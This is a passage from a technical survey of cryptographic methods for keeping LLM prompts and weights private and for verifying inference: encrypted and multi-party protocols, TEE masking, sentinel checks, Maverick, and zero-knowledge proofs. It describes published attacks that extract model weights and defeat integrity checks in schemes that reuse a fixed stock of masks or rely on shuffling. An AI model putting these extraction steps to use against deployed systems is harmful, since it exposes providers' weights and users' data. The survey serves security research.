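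Computing every expert for every token and discarding the unwanted results returns to $L_{\text{dense}}$, but the model loses its speed advantage. Shen and colleagues instead select the expert under encryption. Suppose there are two experts, each with a single weight, 3 and 8, and the token needs the second. The client and server compute the selection $(0, 1)$ as secret shares. The client then sends its share encrypted, and the server combines it with its own share to get an encryption of the whole selection. The server calculates $0 \cdot 3 + 1 \cdot 8$ on the ciphertext and gets an encryption of 8 without learning which expert it came from. It then multiplies this encrypted weight by the encrypted data, which takes more computation than using an unencrypted weight but happens for only one expert.

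In the smaller test model, increasing the number of experts from 32 to 128 raised the running time from 2.04 to 2.52 minutes. With BumbleBee, an earlier protocol that computes all experts, the running time rose from 3.51 to 9.76 minutes.

*SecureRouter* hides a similar choice. It keeps several models of different sizes and picks one for each request under encryption, which makes inference up to 1.95 times faster. But if an easy request finishes sooner because a smaller model ran, the servers can infer the choice from the running time. The leakage function would have to include this information, or the system would have to pad all requests to the same running time and lose the speedup.

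### What it costs

These are some of the most recent figures:

| Source | Design | Model and input | Hardware and network | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Two-party hybrid | BERT-base, 128 tokens | One A100 GPU; 1 Gbps, or 100 Mbps with 80 ms round trip | 2.1 or 8.9 minutes |
| Shen and colleagues | Two-party hybrid | Switch-Base, 7 billion parameters in 128 experts, 8 tokens | Two servers without GPUs; 1 Gbps, or 400 Mbps with 4 ms delay | 12.1 or 14.7 minutes |
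| Fan and colleagues | Purely homomorphic | Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | One H100 GPU | 6.1 minutes |
| You and colleagues | Purely homomorphic | Llama-3-8B, 128 private tokens | One or eight H100 GPUs | 94.5 or 25.3 seconds |
| Yu and colleagues | Purely homomorphic | Llama-3-8B, each generated token | GPU | Under 100 seconds |

Without encryption, BERT-base takes about 4.5 milliseconds on the same A100, so the hybrid protocol is roughly 30,000 times slower. Zhu and colleagues measured the computation time and added a network delay calculated from the number of messages and bytes, rather than running the protocol over a real network.

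The two Llama figures for 128 tokens cover only prompt processing. At close to 100 seconds per generated token, a 500-token answer would take the hospital almost 14 hours. The hospital's note is also about thirty times as long as the prompts in these tests. In the tests by You and colleagues, eight GPUs processed the Llama prompt less than four times as fast as one, because they spent much of their time waiting or exchanging data.

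Published times can differ widely even for the same system. *From Models to Services* (2026) gives about five minutes per token for PUMA, a three-party protocol and the first to run a model with 7 billion parameters. Das et al. use 164 seconds because they count only the additional time for the second token, leaving out the prompt. THOR's developers reported 602 seconds for BERT-base on one A100, while You et al. ran the same algorithm on an A100 in 24.6 seconds with better software.

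Zhu and colleagues ran their hybrid protocol with a slower encryption library similar to THOR's and found it 3.5 times faster than THOR on a fast network. They concluded that hybrids are much more efficient than purely homomorphic designs when the client can take part. The improved THOR casts doubt on that conclusion because it is faster than even their optimized hybrid, which takes 2.1 minutes. However, the two use different software, so this doesn't prove that the purely homomorphic design is better.

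To test how common such problems are, Das and colleagues recorded the assumptions behind the 62 systems and checked all 1,891 pairs against eight conditions, such as having the same adversary model, type of workload, kind of approximation and way of counting costs. Of the 395 pairs with the same type of workload, only one met all eight conditions, because one team had reimplemented the other's system. Even those two teams disagree on whether the client's preparation counts toward the total time. The most frequent conflict was different trust assumptions, which affected 1,422 pairs.

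The authors extracted these details by hand, then corrected 4% of the entries after having a language model reread the papers as a check. Their standard is strict, and a pair that fails one condition can still support a rough comparison. But it is hard to dismiss their finding that none of the 62 headline speedups came from better cryptography alone. Each also involved a different model, rougher approximations, faster hardware or a narrower count of the costs.

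According to the same analysis, the largest model run with conventional cryptographic protection has stayed at 13 billion parameters since 2024. SIGMA, the system that set this record, relies on a dealer, and its reported time excludes the preparation, which produces hundreds of gigabytes of key material per request. For a model with 70 billion parameters, Das and colleagues project between two minutes and several hours per token, depending on the protocol. The hospital could currently use these techniques for short classification tasks with small models, but hardly for a conversation with a large one.

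| Construction | Prompt and output confidentiality | Weight confidentiality | Right model and configuration | Correct computation | Who can check, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-party hybrid protocol | Semi-honest provider and host; relies on lattice-based encryption and fresh random masks; leaks architecture, lengths and timing, and expert choices unless the protocol hides them | Semi-honest client; relies on the same assumptions; leaks architecture and what the answers reveal. Against host: none | None | Only if both parties follow the protocol, up to approximation error | Nobody |
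| Protocol among two or three servers | Semi-honest servers that do not collude, including any dealer; same leakage | Same servers, if they hold the weights only as shares; leaks architecture and what the answers reveal | None | Only if all parties follow the protocol, up to approximation error | Nobody |
| Purely homomorphic inference | Semi-honest provider and host; relies on lattice-based encryption and, with bootstrapping, on the safety of publishing an encrypted key; leaks architecture, lengths and running time | Semi-honest client in some designs, not a goal in others; leaks what the answers reveal. Against host: none | None | Only if the server follows the protocol, up to approximation error | Nobody |
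| Multi-party computation with malicious security | Malicious parties, up to the number the protocol tolerates; relies on secret tags and, in some designs, an honest-but-curious helper; same leakage | Same adversary; leaks what the answers reveal | None, unless the protocol also checks the weights against a commitment | Malicious parties, for whatever weights the provider entered; error is the chance of guessing a tag | The parties themselves, before they accept the answer |

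## Outsourcing matrix products under masks or shuffles

The steps that slow down encrypted inference, such as softmax, take little computation on unencrypted data, while matrix products take a lot but are easy to disguise. Several designs therefore have a trusted party, either a TEE or the hospital's own computer, keep the secrets and compute the small nonlinear steps. An untrusted GPU computes the matrix products on disguised data that the trusted party sends it.

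Slalom, a system from 2019, combined a TEE with an ordinary GPU. It checked the GPU's results with Freivalds' algorithm and hid the inputs with random masks.

### Checking a product without repeating it

Suppose the trusted party sends out two matrices and the GPU returns a claimed product:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

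The trusted party picks a random vector $r$, say $(1,2)$, and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. It first computes $Br = (17, 23)$ and then $A(17,23) = (63, 143)$. $Cr$ is also $(63, 143)$, so the trusted party accepts the result. If the GPU had returned 51 instead of 50, $Cr$ would be $(63, 145)$ and the trusted party would reject it.

For $n \times n$ matrices, the check takes about $3n^2$ multiplications, while the product takes $n^3$ by the standard method. With $n = 4{,}096$, the check takes about 50 million multiplications and the product about 69 billion.

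The arithmetic wraps around at a prime $q$. Let $E = C - AB$ be the error. The check passes only if $Er = 0$. In the example, $E$ has a single nonzero entry in the lower right corner, so $Er = (0, r_2)$ and the error escapes only if $r_2$ happens to be 0. For any wrong result, the soundness error of one check is

$$\Pr[\text{accept and } C \ne AB] \le \frac{1}{q},$$

and $k$ independent checks reduce it to $q^{-k}$. With a 31-bit prime, one check misses an error about once in two billion attempts. The bound holds even against a host with unlimited computing power, but only if $r$ stays secret until the result arrives. A host that knows $r = (1,2)$ can change the bottom row to $(45, 49)$, which also gives 143.

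While a model generates an answer, it multiplies each weight matrix $W$ by one vector $x$ at a time, so this check takes as much computation as the product itself. Slalom avoids this by computing $s = r^{\top}W$ in advance and testing whether $s \cdot x = r \cdot y$ for each returned vector $y$. Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026), in *Maverick*, point out that the precomputed secret leaks as the trusted party reuses it, so it can be used for only a limited number of requests.

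### Hiding the input

To hide $x$, the trusted party adds a random vector $m$. Suppose the arithmetic is modulo 101, $x$ is $(5, 7)$ and $m$ is $(60, 90)$. The GPU receives $(65, 97)$ and returns $A(65, 97) = (57, 78)$. The trusted party subtracts $Am = (38, 35)$ to get $Ax = (19, 43)$. As in FuseFSS, the uniformly random mask hides $x$ completely.

However, computing $Am$ takes as much work as computing $Ax$. Slalom computed $Am$ before the request arrived, so the client waited less, but the total work stayed the same.

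Like a Beaver triple, each mask can be used safely only once. If the trusted party hides $x$ and $x'$ with the same mask, the host can subtract one masked input from the other and get $x - x'$.

In a model's first layer, the vector at each position depends only on the token there. If two hospital notes follow the same form, the difference between their vectors is zero except where the notes differ. With public weights, the host can add a nonzero difference to the vector of each of the 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary and check whether the result is another token's vector. A match reveals the words in both notes at that position.

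### Masks from a fixed stock

The cost of fresh masks tempts designers to reuse old ones in new mixtures. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, studied systems that protect a company's model on a device the customer controls. A TEE on the device holds the secrets, and the device's GPU does the heavy work, an arrangement called *partial TEE shielding*. With fresh masks, Llama-3-8B took 187 seconds to produce its first token from a 128-token prompt. With ten masks $n_1, \dots, n_{10}$ prepared in advance, it took 3.61 seconds. For each request, the TEE mixes the ten with random coefficients:

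$$m = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \alpha_i n_i, \qquad mW = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \alpha_i\,(n_i W).$$

The resulting masks all lie in the small space that the ten vectors span. Suppose the stock contains only $n = (1, 3)$. To hide $x = (5, 7)$, the TEE might send $(25, 67)$ with $\alpha = 20$ or $(35, 97)$ with $\alpha = 30$. In both cases, three times the first entry minus the second is 8, which is also $3 \cdot 5 - 7$. The host learns this value whatever $\alpha$ the TEE chooses. With ten masks and vectors of 14,336 entries, the host learns 14,326 independent linear combinations of the entries of $x$.

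Saini and colleagues used this weakness in two attacks. The first targeted a version of TransLinkGuard, which shuffles the rows and columns of the weights in a secret order and masks the inputs. The attacker controls the device and can feed the TEE any input. Inputs of zero return only shuffled noise, and slightly more than ten of them reveal the space the noise lies in. The attacker then filters out the noise and sends one input per coordinate to see where the shuffle moves that coordinate. For one layer of Llama-3-8B, this took 14,346 queries and 6.2 minutes. One layer of a 405-billion-parameter model took 100.7 minutes. The reconstructed 8B model matched the original's 82.34% accuracy on a mathematics test. Without the TEE, it generated 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version.

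The second attack defeated the integrity checks in Soter and TSQP. Their TEE hides test inputs with known answers among the real inputs, and it mixes these tests from a fixed stock of ten. The attacker records two batches of traffic and computes the space they share, which contains the test inputs. The attacker can then answer the tests correctly and falsify everything else. A larger stock only made the attacks take proportionally longer, and using a random part of the stock for each request didn't stop them.

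Saini and colleagues ran the attacks on simulations of the protocols, and the integrity attack used artificial data in place of a model's real intermediate values. They gave TransLinkGuard a fixed stock of masks because they judged it would otherwise be too slow for large language models. Their result is convincing against any fixed stock, but it does not apply to masks generated fresh each time.

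Neither attack targeted prompts, but a service that drew every client's masks from one stock would still expose them. The host could pose as a client, send its own text, calculate the resulting vectors from public weights and subtract them from the masked ones to learn the space of the masks. It could then filter the masks out of the hospital's vectors. Slalom at the Carnival, a 2024 follow-up, derived masks from public data to avoid computing each one separately, but Merbaum and colleagues report that one version leaks linear information about the client's input.

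### Shuffled values

Shuffling is cheaper than masking because the trusted party has nothing to subtract afterwards. Let $\pi$ be a matrix that reorders the entries of a vector. If the host holds the weights with their rows in the same new order, the two changes cancel:

$$(x\pi)(\pi^{\top}W) = xW.$$

For example, $(5,7)$ times $\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}$ is $(26, 38)$, and swapping both the vector's entries and the matrix's rows gives the same product, $(7,5)$ times $\begin{pmatrix}3&4\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$. The GPU can also compute functions like GELU on shuffled values, because GELU acts on each entry separately. These defenses assume that the host can't use the data without the secret order, and a vector of 4,096 entries has more than $10^{13{,}000}$ possible orders.

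An attacker doesn't need to try every possible shuffle, because shuffling moves values without changing them. A host that knows the weights can repeat the token-by-token search that Luo and colleagues ran on stolen key-value caches. The only added step is to sort the entries of each candidate's vector and of the shuffled vector before comparing the two.

Shuffled weights have a similar weakness if the secret model is adapted from a public one, because its weights stay close enough to the public ones for an attacker to match them and recover the order. Saini and colleagues note that earlier attacks of this type require the attacker to know the public model, while theirs does not. Das and colleagues describe the 2026 attacks on such schemes as severe. Some recovered weights despite shuffling, and others reconstructed inputs from the intermediate values of models split between client and server.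 Shuffling alone is therefore a poor basis for any confidentiality claim about a public model.

### Verification as a by-product of privacy

These attacks apply to weak disguises. When the prompt is well hidden, the client can also use that secrecy to check the provider. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from the blockchain company Ritual, proposes hiding test tokens in a prompt that the provider can't read. It assumes a malicious provider, a model with public weights, and a separate mechanism, such as multi-party computation, to keep the prompt secret.

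The client inserts three *sentinel tokens* at random positions and changes the attention rules so that the sentinels and the real text don't affect each other. The provider returns the scores for every position, and the client compares the sentinels' scores with a precomputed table. Across all models tested, honest runs with different batch sizes differed by at most 10.9 in total. The closest dishonest variant, a model retrained for a single step, differed by at least 471, and an 8-bit version by at least 3,499. Pal and colleagues suggest a threshold between 15 and 20. They varied only the batch size, so a service that runs on several kinds of chips might need a higher threshold.

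The provider has little chance of guessing the positions of the three sentinels, since a 128-token prompt allows 366,145 possible placements. But many multi-party protocols keep each token in its own slot, so the provider can skip slots at random. If it skips 10% of a 4,000-token note, it has about a 73% chance of leaving all three sentinels intact, and the model may never process the line that lists the patient's medication.

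A second version of the protocol addresses this. The client mixes one of 100 random noise patterns into the real tokens, and a small trained program guesses from each returned vector which pattern the client used. If the provider skips a token, the guess for that token has at most a 1% chance of being right. But the program is only about 99% accurate on honest results, and the client accepts only if every guess is right. By the formula in the paper, an honest provider would fail the test on a 128-token prompt 72% of the time. To avoid these false alarms, the client would have to tolerate some wrong guesses, which would let a cheating provider skip a few tokens. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that the method has neither perfect soundness nor perfect completeness.

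This version, run with the two-party protocol SIGMA on Llama-2-7B, took 22 seconds for one token, while a zero-knowledge proof by zkLLM took 370 seconds. For 100 tokens, the times were 38 minutes and 10 hours. SIGMA's published times leave out its dealer's preparation, so this comparison may favor the SIGMA version.

If the computing parties collude, they can read the prompt and find the sentinels, so the client loses both confidentiality and verification. Pal and colleagues also suggest their method as a safeguard for TEEs whose attestation has failed, but it helps only if the TEE still hides the prompt. A provider with a stolen attestation key can run the service on an ordinary machine, where it can read the prompt and find the sentinels.

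### Masks that are easy to remove

Maverick, by Merbaum and colleagues, keeps Slalom's structure but replaces its resource-intensive preparation. The client computes the nonlinear steps, and one server, which may be malicious, multiplies by the public weights.

The check uses only a few random entries of the result, so the client needs only a few rows of the prepared data. On its own, such a check would usually miss a single wrong entry among thousands. Maverick therefore first applies an *error-correcting code*, which turns any nonzero error into a longer vector with nonzero entries in at least a fraction $\delta$ of its places. A random check of $t$ places then misses the error with probability at most

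$$(1-\delta)^t + \frac{1}{q-1}.$$

With $\delta = 1/2$, $t = 31$ and a 31-bit prime, this probability is about one in a billion, and a second check brings it far below the target of $2^{-40}$. The prepared data consists of the encoded weights, so it contains no secrets and anyone can recompute it.

The masks also come from a code. The client picks a vector $e$ with about 155 random nonzero entries and computes the mask $m = Ge$, where the public matrix $G$ has more columns than rows. Since the preparation included $WG$, the client gets $Wm = (WG)e$ by adding up about 155 scaled columns of $WG$. The columns are fixed here too, but they span the whole space, which leaves no gap for the attack by Saini and colleagues to exploit. Secrecy instead depends on the *dual learning parity with noise* (dual-LPN) assumption that nobody with realistic computing power can distinguish $Ge$ from a random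 vector. This is a conjecture for the codes in Maverick, which resist the known attacks.

For a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns, the client's work took 7.3 milliseconds on one processor thread, compared with 135 milliseconds for the full product. Preparation, done once per matrix, took about four and a half minutes. For matrices with 1,024 or fewer rows and columns, outsourcing gives the client more work than it saves.

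Maverick can run without masks, in which case the provider can read the note but the hospital can still check the answer. The server streams the result of every matrix product, and the client recomputes the steps between them. Honest machines can agree exactly because the matrix products use integers and the other steps use only basic operations that the floating-point standard defines to the last bit. A laptop without a separate GPU generated 8 verified tokens per second with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 7 to 15 with Llama 4, whose weights take up about 400 GB. Each Qwen3 token required 13.8 MB of traffic.

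The client verifies an integer version of the model, as in Solberg's system. Merbaum and colleagues measured how well this version predicts a standard text, and the score changed by at most 0.04% for two Qwen models and 0.2% for Llama 4. This suggests little loss of quality, but the score doesn't measure how often the most likely token changes.

With masks, every matrix product needs a round trip, and Qwen3 needs 257 per token. At 10 milliseconds per round trip, network delay alone would add more than 21 minutes to a 500-token answer. Merbaum and colleagues therefore recommend the masked mode when a trusted GPU, such as one in a TEE, is next to an untrusted one. With two H200 GPUs and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, they processed a prompt of about 4,000 tokens at 895 tokens per second and generated 18.9 tokens per second. At those speeds, the hospital's note and a 500-token answer would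 take about half a minute, but these figures exclude the time needed to prepare the masks. The hospital would also have to trust the TEE again.

The server learns the model and the length and timing of each request. With a mixture-of-experts model, it would also learn which experts are chosen, as in a carelessly designed hybrid protocol, unless the client requests all experts. MOSAIC, a similar system, also hides the weights from the untrusted GPUs, but it adds noise to the output and doesn't verify the GPUs' results. In the comparison by Merbaum and colleagues, it generated 1.8 tokens per second with three untrusted GPUs.

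Maverick's main practical drawback is storage. For Qwen3, a client that reuses its secret check values needs 1.65 GB, but one that draws new values for each request has to store 256 GB of prepared data, eight times the size of the weights.

| Construction | Prompt and output confidentiality | Weight confidentiality | Right model and configuration | Correct computation | Who can check, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
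| TEE with fresh masks and Freivalds' check, as in Slalom | Malicious host; relies on the TEE and on using each mask once; leaks lengths and timing | None; the GPU holds the weights | Malicious host; relies on the TEE having check values for the right weights | Malicious host; relies on the TEE; error at most $1/q$ per check | The TEE, for each product; the client through attestation |
| TEE with masks from a fixed stock, or shuffling alone | None against a host that knows the weights and can send its own requests | None against someone who can query the TEE, or who knows the public model behind the secret one | None if the test inputs come from a fixed stock | Same | Nobody reliably |
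| Sentinel tokens and noise on top of private inference | Same as the underlying privacy mechanism | Not applicable, because the weights are public | Malicious provider that can't read the prompt; relies on a trusted table of scores and a threshold | Same provider; relies on a trained program with 99% accuracy; honest results often fail a strict test | The client, after each token or at the end of the answer |
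| Maverick without masks | None against the provider | Not applicable, because the weights are public | Malicious provider with unlimited computing power; relies on correct prepared data; error about $2^{-40}$; covers the integer version of the model | Same | The client, after each token or at the end of the answer |
| Maverick with masks | Malicious provider; relies on the dual-LPN assumption, and on a TEE if the trusted part runs in one; leaks lengths and timing, and possibly expert choices | Not applicable, because the weights are public | Same as without masks | Same as without masks | The trusted part, after each token or at the end of the answer |

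## Zero-knowledge proofs that the committed model ran

Maverick works only for models with public weights. A *zero-knowledge proof* also works for closed models, because the provider generates the proof and sends it with the answer. The hospital checks the proof against the provider's published commitment without seeing the weights.

### What the provider proves

The provider publishes a commitment $C$ to its weights and the architecture $A$, meaning the number, size and type of the layers. For a request $x$ it returns an answer $y$ and a proof. In the usual setup, which *Hollow-LLM Attack* describes, the proof covers this relation between public and secret data:

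$$\mathcal{R} = \big\{\big((A, C, x, y),\ (W, \rho)\big) : \mathrm{Commit}(W;\rho) = C \ \text{ and } \ f_{A,W}(x) = y\big\}.$$

The provider proves that it knows weights $W$ and a salt $\rho$ that open the commitment, and that the architecture with these weights turns $x$ into $y$. Proving only that such weights exist would guarantee very little. A hash is far shorter than the weights, so countless other sets of weights have the same hash, although nobody can find them.

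| Item | Who sees it |
|---|---|
| Architecture and lookup tables | Everyone |
| Commitment to the weights | Everyone |
| Prompt and answer | Provider and verifier; some systems can hide the prompt from an outside auditor |
| Sampling rule and random seed, if the proof covers sampling | Provider and verifier |
| Weights and salt | Provider only |
| Every vector computed inside the model | Provider only |

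The proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier's items are its complete leakage function.

The proof shows only that the provider ran the model it committed to, so a provider that committed to a hollow model can still pass. The proof also does not show when the provider did the computation. Because the computation is deterministic, a provider can answer immediately and rerun the computation later to prove only the requests that an auditor selects.

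### Turning a model into equations

Proof systems calculate with integers modulo a prime, so the provider first converts the model to integers. In Sable, Solberg stores the vectors passed between layers as 24-bit integers. Each layer then becomes a list of equations.

A matrix product is already an equation, but rounding has to be expressed as an equation plus a bound on the remainder. Suppose the model divides 50 by 8 and rounds down to 6. The provider supplies the quotient 6 and the remainder 2, and the proof shows that $50 = 8 \cdot 6 + 2$ and that the remainder lies between 0 and 7. Without the bound, the provider could claim a quotient of 5 with a remainder of 10. The conditions for each rounding step must allow exactly one result, since otherwise the provider could influence the model's answer.

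Proving a 500-token answer requires only one pass through the model, even though generating it takes 500 steps. Each token depends only on earlier ones, so running the model once over the prompt and the finished answer gives the same scores as generating the answer token by token. For the hospital's 4,000-token note and a 500-token answer, the proof covers 4,499 positions, because the last token is never fed back into the model.

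The provider commits to the weights once and, for each request, to the intermediate values, called the *trace*. For a sequence of 16,384 tokens through the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the trace contains about $6 \times 10^{11}$ numbers. The verifier can't read that many, so it needs a way to check sums with very many terms from a few short messages.

### Checking a sum without adding it up

The *sumcheck protocol*, published by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan in 1992, does this. Take the polynomial

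$$g(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + 3x_1x_2 + x_2.$$

The prover claims that a polynomial's values at the four points where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0 or 1 add up to 9. The values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the claim is true. The verifier could add these four numbers itself, but with 30 variables it would have to add about a billion.

1. The prover leaves $x_1$ open as $X$ and adds up over $x_2$. It sends $g(X,0) + g(X,1) = 7X + 1$.
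2. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and gets $1 + 8 = 9$, which matches the claim. It then picks a random challenge, say 5, and computes $7 \cdot 5 + 1 = 36$. The prover must now show that $g(5,0) + g(5,1) = 36$.
3. The prover sends $g(5, X) = 10 + 16X$.
4. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and gets $10 + 26 = 36$. It picks another challenge, say 3, and computes $10 + 16 \cdot 3 = 58$.
5. The verifier calculates $g(5,3) = 10 + 45 + 3 = 58$ itself and accepts.

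Each round removes one variable, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 short rounds and one evaluation of $g$.

Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 10. The honest message $7X + 1$ would fail, so the prover sends a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 10, such as $8X + 1$. At the challenge 5 this gives 41, while the true value is 36. The prover has to lie again and sends a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 41, such as $10 + 21X$. At the challenge 3 this gives 73, but the verifier calculates $g(5,3) = 58$ and rejects.

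The liar escapes only if a false message happens to agree with the true one at the random challenge. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, and two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree in at most $d$ points. With $n$ variables and challenges from a set $\mathbb{F}$, the soundness error is therefore at most

$$\frac{n\,d}{|\mathbb{F}|}.$$

Sable's numbers are integers modulo a prime of about two billion. If the challenges came from that range, a sumcheck with 12 variables and degree 2 would accept about one false claim in 90 million, and a dishonest prover can make that many attempts. Solberg therefore draws the challenges from a larger number system with about $2^{124}$ elements, which reduces the sumcheck's error to about $2^{-119}$.

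### Matrix products

To apply sumcheck to a matrix product, the prover treats a list of numbers as a function. The list $(1, 3)$ becomes $(1-X)\cdot 1 + X \cdot 3$, which equals 1 at $X=0$ and 3 at $X=1$ and is defined for every other $X$ too. The function for a longer list has one variable for each binary digit of an entry's position. The polynomial $g$ above is the function for the list $0, 1, 2, 6$.

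Take the product from the example of Freivalds' check:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

The verifier picks a random row position, 2, and a random column position, 3. At row position 2, the first matrix gives $-1\cdot(1,2) + 2\cdot(3,4) = (5, 6)$. At column position 3, the second matrix gives $(8, 10)$ in the same way. The claimed product gives 100 at these positions, so if it is correct, $5 \cdot 8 + 6 \cdot 10$ must also be 100.

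Sumcheck proves that last equation. The prover sends $(5 + X)(8 + 2X) = 40 + 18X + 2X^2$, and the verifier confirms that its values at 0 and 1, 40 and 60, add to 100. At a random challenge of 4, the polynomial equals 144. The verifier now needs only one number from each matrix, 9 and 16, whose product is 144.

In a language model, one of these numbers comes from the weights and the other from the layer's input. The prover justifies the first by opening the weight commitment at the random position. The second becomes a claim about the previous step's output, and the next sumcheck proves that claim. The proof works backward from the answer to the prompt's tokens, which the verifier knows.

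The extra work for sumcheck grows only with the number of entries in the matrices, about 17 million for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. As with encrypted inference, the matrix products therefore don't account for the largest share of the work.

### Nonlinear functions

Functions such as the exponential in softmax have no short exact formula in integers. The prover and verifier instead agree on a table of all permitted input-output pairs, and the prover gives a *lookup argument*, which is a proof that every pair it used is in the table.

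Suppose the function is $8e^{-x}$, rounded to a whole number. The table contains the pairs $(0,8)$, $(1,3)$, $(2,1)$ and $(3,0)$. After the prover has committed to the pairs it used, the verifier picks a random number, say 10, and turns each pair into one number by adding 10 times the output to the input. The table becomes 80, 31, 12 and 3. If the model applied the function to 1, 1 and 2, the prover used 31, 31 and 12. It reports how often it used each table entry, and the verifier tests this equation at a random $Z$:

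$$\frac{1}{Z-31} + \frac{1}{Z-31} + \frac{1}{Z-12} = \frac{0}{Z-80} + \frac{2}{Z-31} + \frac{1}{Z-12} + \frac{0}{Z-3}.$$

A prover that claimed the output 2 for the input 2 would have used 22, which would put $1/(Z-22)$ on the left side, and no term on the right could balance it. Another series of sumchecks lets the verifier confirm such equations without reading all the terms. In a long equation, the fractions on each side are added in a tree, where each layer combines neighboring fractions.

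The method, called LogUp, can accept false entries when it works modulo a small prime $p$, because any number added to itself $p$ times gives zero. A prover could use the false entry 22 exactly $p$ times, and the terms would cancel. This is a practical danger for Sable, because a 16,384-token sequence needs about $7 \times 10^{11}$ lookups and its prime is only about $2 \times 10^9$. Solberg splits the lookups into groups of at most $2^{30}$, each with its own count.

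Lookups and the commitment to the trace account for most of the proving time. Attention adds to both, because every pair of positions has a score in every attention head, and each score needs a committed value and a lookup. Doubling the text length quadruples the number of scores. In the 16,384-token example, there are about $3.4 \times 10^{11}$ scores, more than half of the trace.

### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

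So far the verifier has to answer each message with a random challenge, and the proof convinces only that verifier. A prover that knew the challenges in advance could cheat. In the first example, if it knew the first challenge would be 5, it could claim a sum of 18 and send $6X + 6$. The values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to 18, and its value at 5 is 36, the same as the true message's. The prover could then follow the protocol for the remaining rounds, and the verifier would accept the false sum.

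The *Fiat–Shamir transform* removes the back-and-forth between prover and verifier while keeping the challenges unpredictable. The prover computes each challenge as a hash of everything it has sent so far, starting with the commitment, prompt and answer. If it changes a message, the challenge changes too. The proof is then a single file that anyone can check later by recomputing the hashes.

A dishonest prover can still try false messages in private until one produces a favorable hash, so the error bound must be small enough to withstand many attempts. Solberg proves a bound of $2^{-103}$ per attempt, which includes the effect of a computational puzzle that slows each attempt. A provider that computed $2^{64}$ hashes would succeed with probability at most $2^{-39}$.

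### Privacy from the verifier and privacy from the provider

Sumcheck doesn't hide anything by itself. The message $7X + 1$ reveals that the first two numbers in the list add up to 1. A zero-knowledge system adds random masks to these messages and random values to the committed data.

Sable does neither, so its proofs reveal parts of the trace, and eventually the weights, to whoever checks them. One Sable proof can cover several requests, but the verifier needs every prompt and answer in the batch. If the provider batched the hospital's request with another client's, each client would receive the other's text.

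*NanoZK* hides the weights and the intermediate vectors from clients and auditors. If the prompt is hard to guess, it can also hide the prompt from an auditor by showing the auditor only a commitment to it.

These proofs don't hide the note from the provider, which needs every intermediate value to build them. *NanoZK* suggests combining them with encrypted inference. The prover would then have to build a proof about data it can't read, and each technique already takes a lot of computation on its own.

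### FlashProve

On November 2, 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that also hides the weights. Its Frontier Red Team built the prototype with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Song's FlashProve-Next is a separate proposal.

FlashProve was tested on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's mixture-of-experts model with about 400 billion parameters. The provider takes 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. The provider must then commit again because the randomness that hides the weights is used up.

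Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists the limits Anthropic acknowledges in FlashProve. The system handles at most 1,024 tokens, so the hospital's note doesn't fit. It works only for mixture-of-experts models and hides the weights but not the architecture. Proof generation time could also reveal something about the weights, which this version doesn't prevent.

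### Time, size and hardware

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, put the typical cost of generating cryptographic proofs at 1,000 times the original computation or more, because a general-purpose system performs expensive cryptography for every elementary step. Systems designed for language models have improved on this:

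| System | Model and input | Hardware | Time to prove | Proof size and time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters, one inference | NVIDIA A100 GPU | Under 15 minutes | About 200 KB |
| *NanoZK*, measured | One layer of width 128 | One CPU, no GPU | 94 seconds | 5.7 KB; 1.7 seconds for the attention part |
| *NanoZK*, projected | GPT-2 Small, 124 million parameters, 12 layers | GPUs | About 14 minutes, or 2 minutes on 12 GPUs | About 83 KB |
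| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 1,024 tokens | One H100 GPU and 24 CPU cores | About 110 tokens per second | 18.8 MB; 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads |
| Sable, not zero-knowledge | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 seconds | 135 MiB; 19 seconds on one CPU core |

The projections for *NanoZK* assume that a GPU speeds up the slowest step by a factor of 15 to 30, extrapolated from a published factor of 30 for much larger inputs. The largest complete layer the system proved is a sixth as wide as GPT-2's, and a complete layer of width 256 needed more than the machine's 64 GB of memory. *NanoZK* proves each layer separately and links the proofs with hashes, so several machines can share the work. In a test on one CPU, however, running the parts in parallel made proving only 2.66 times faster.

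FlashProve's 110 tokens per second is an average over batches of 24 requests, according to Solberg. One batch takes about 3.7 minutes, and a client has to wait for the whole batch. Each token uses only about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters, so there is less work to prove than the model's size suggests. FlashProve is still much faster than an earlier system, VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to Infobae's report on Anthropic's paper. The company Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens per second for a different model but has not released its code.

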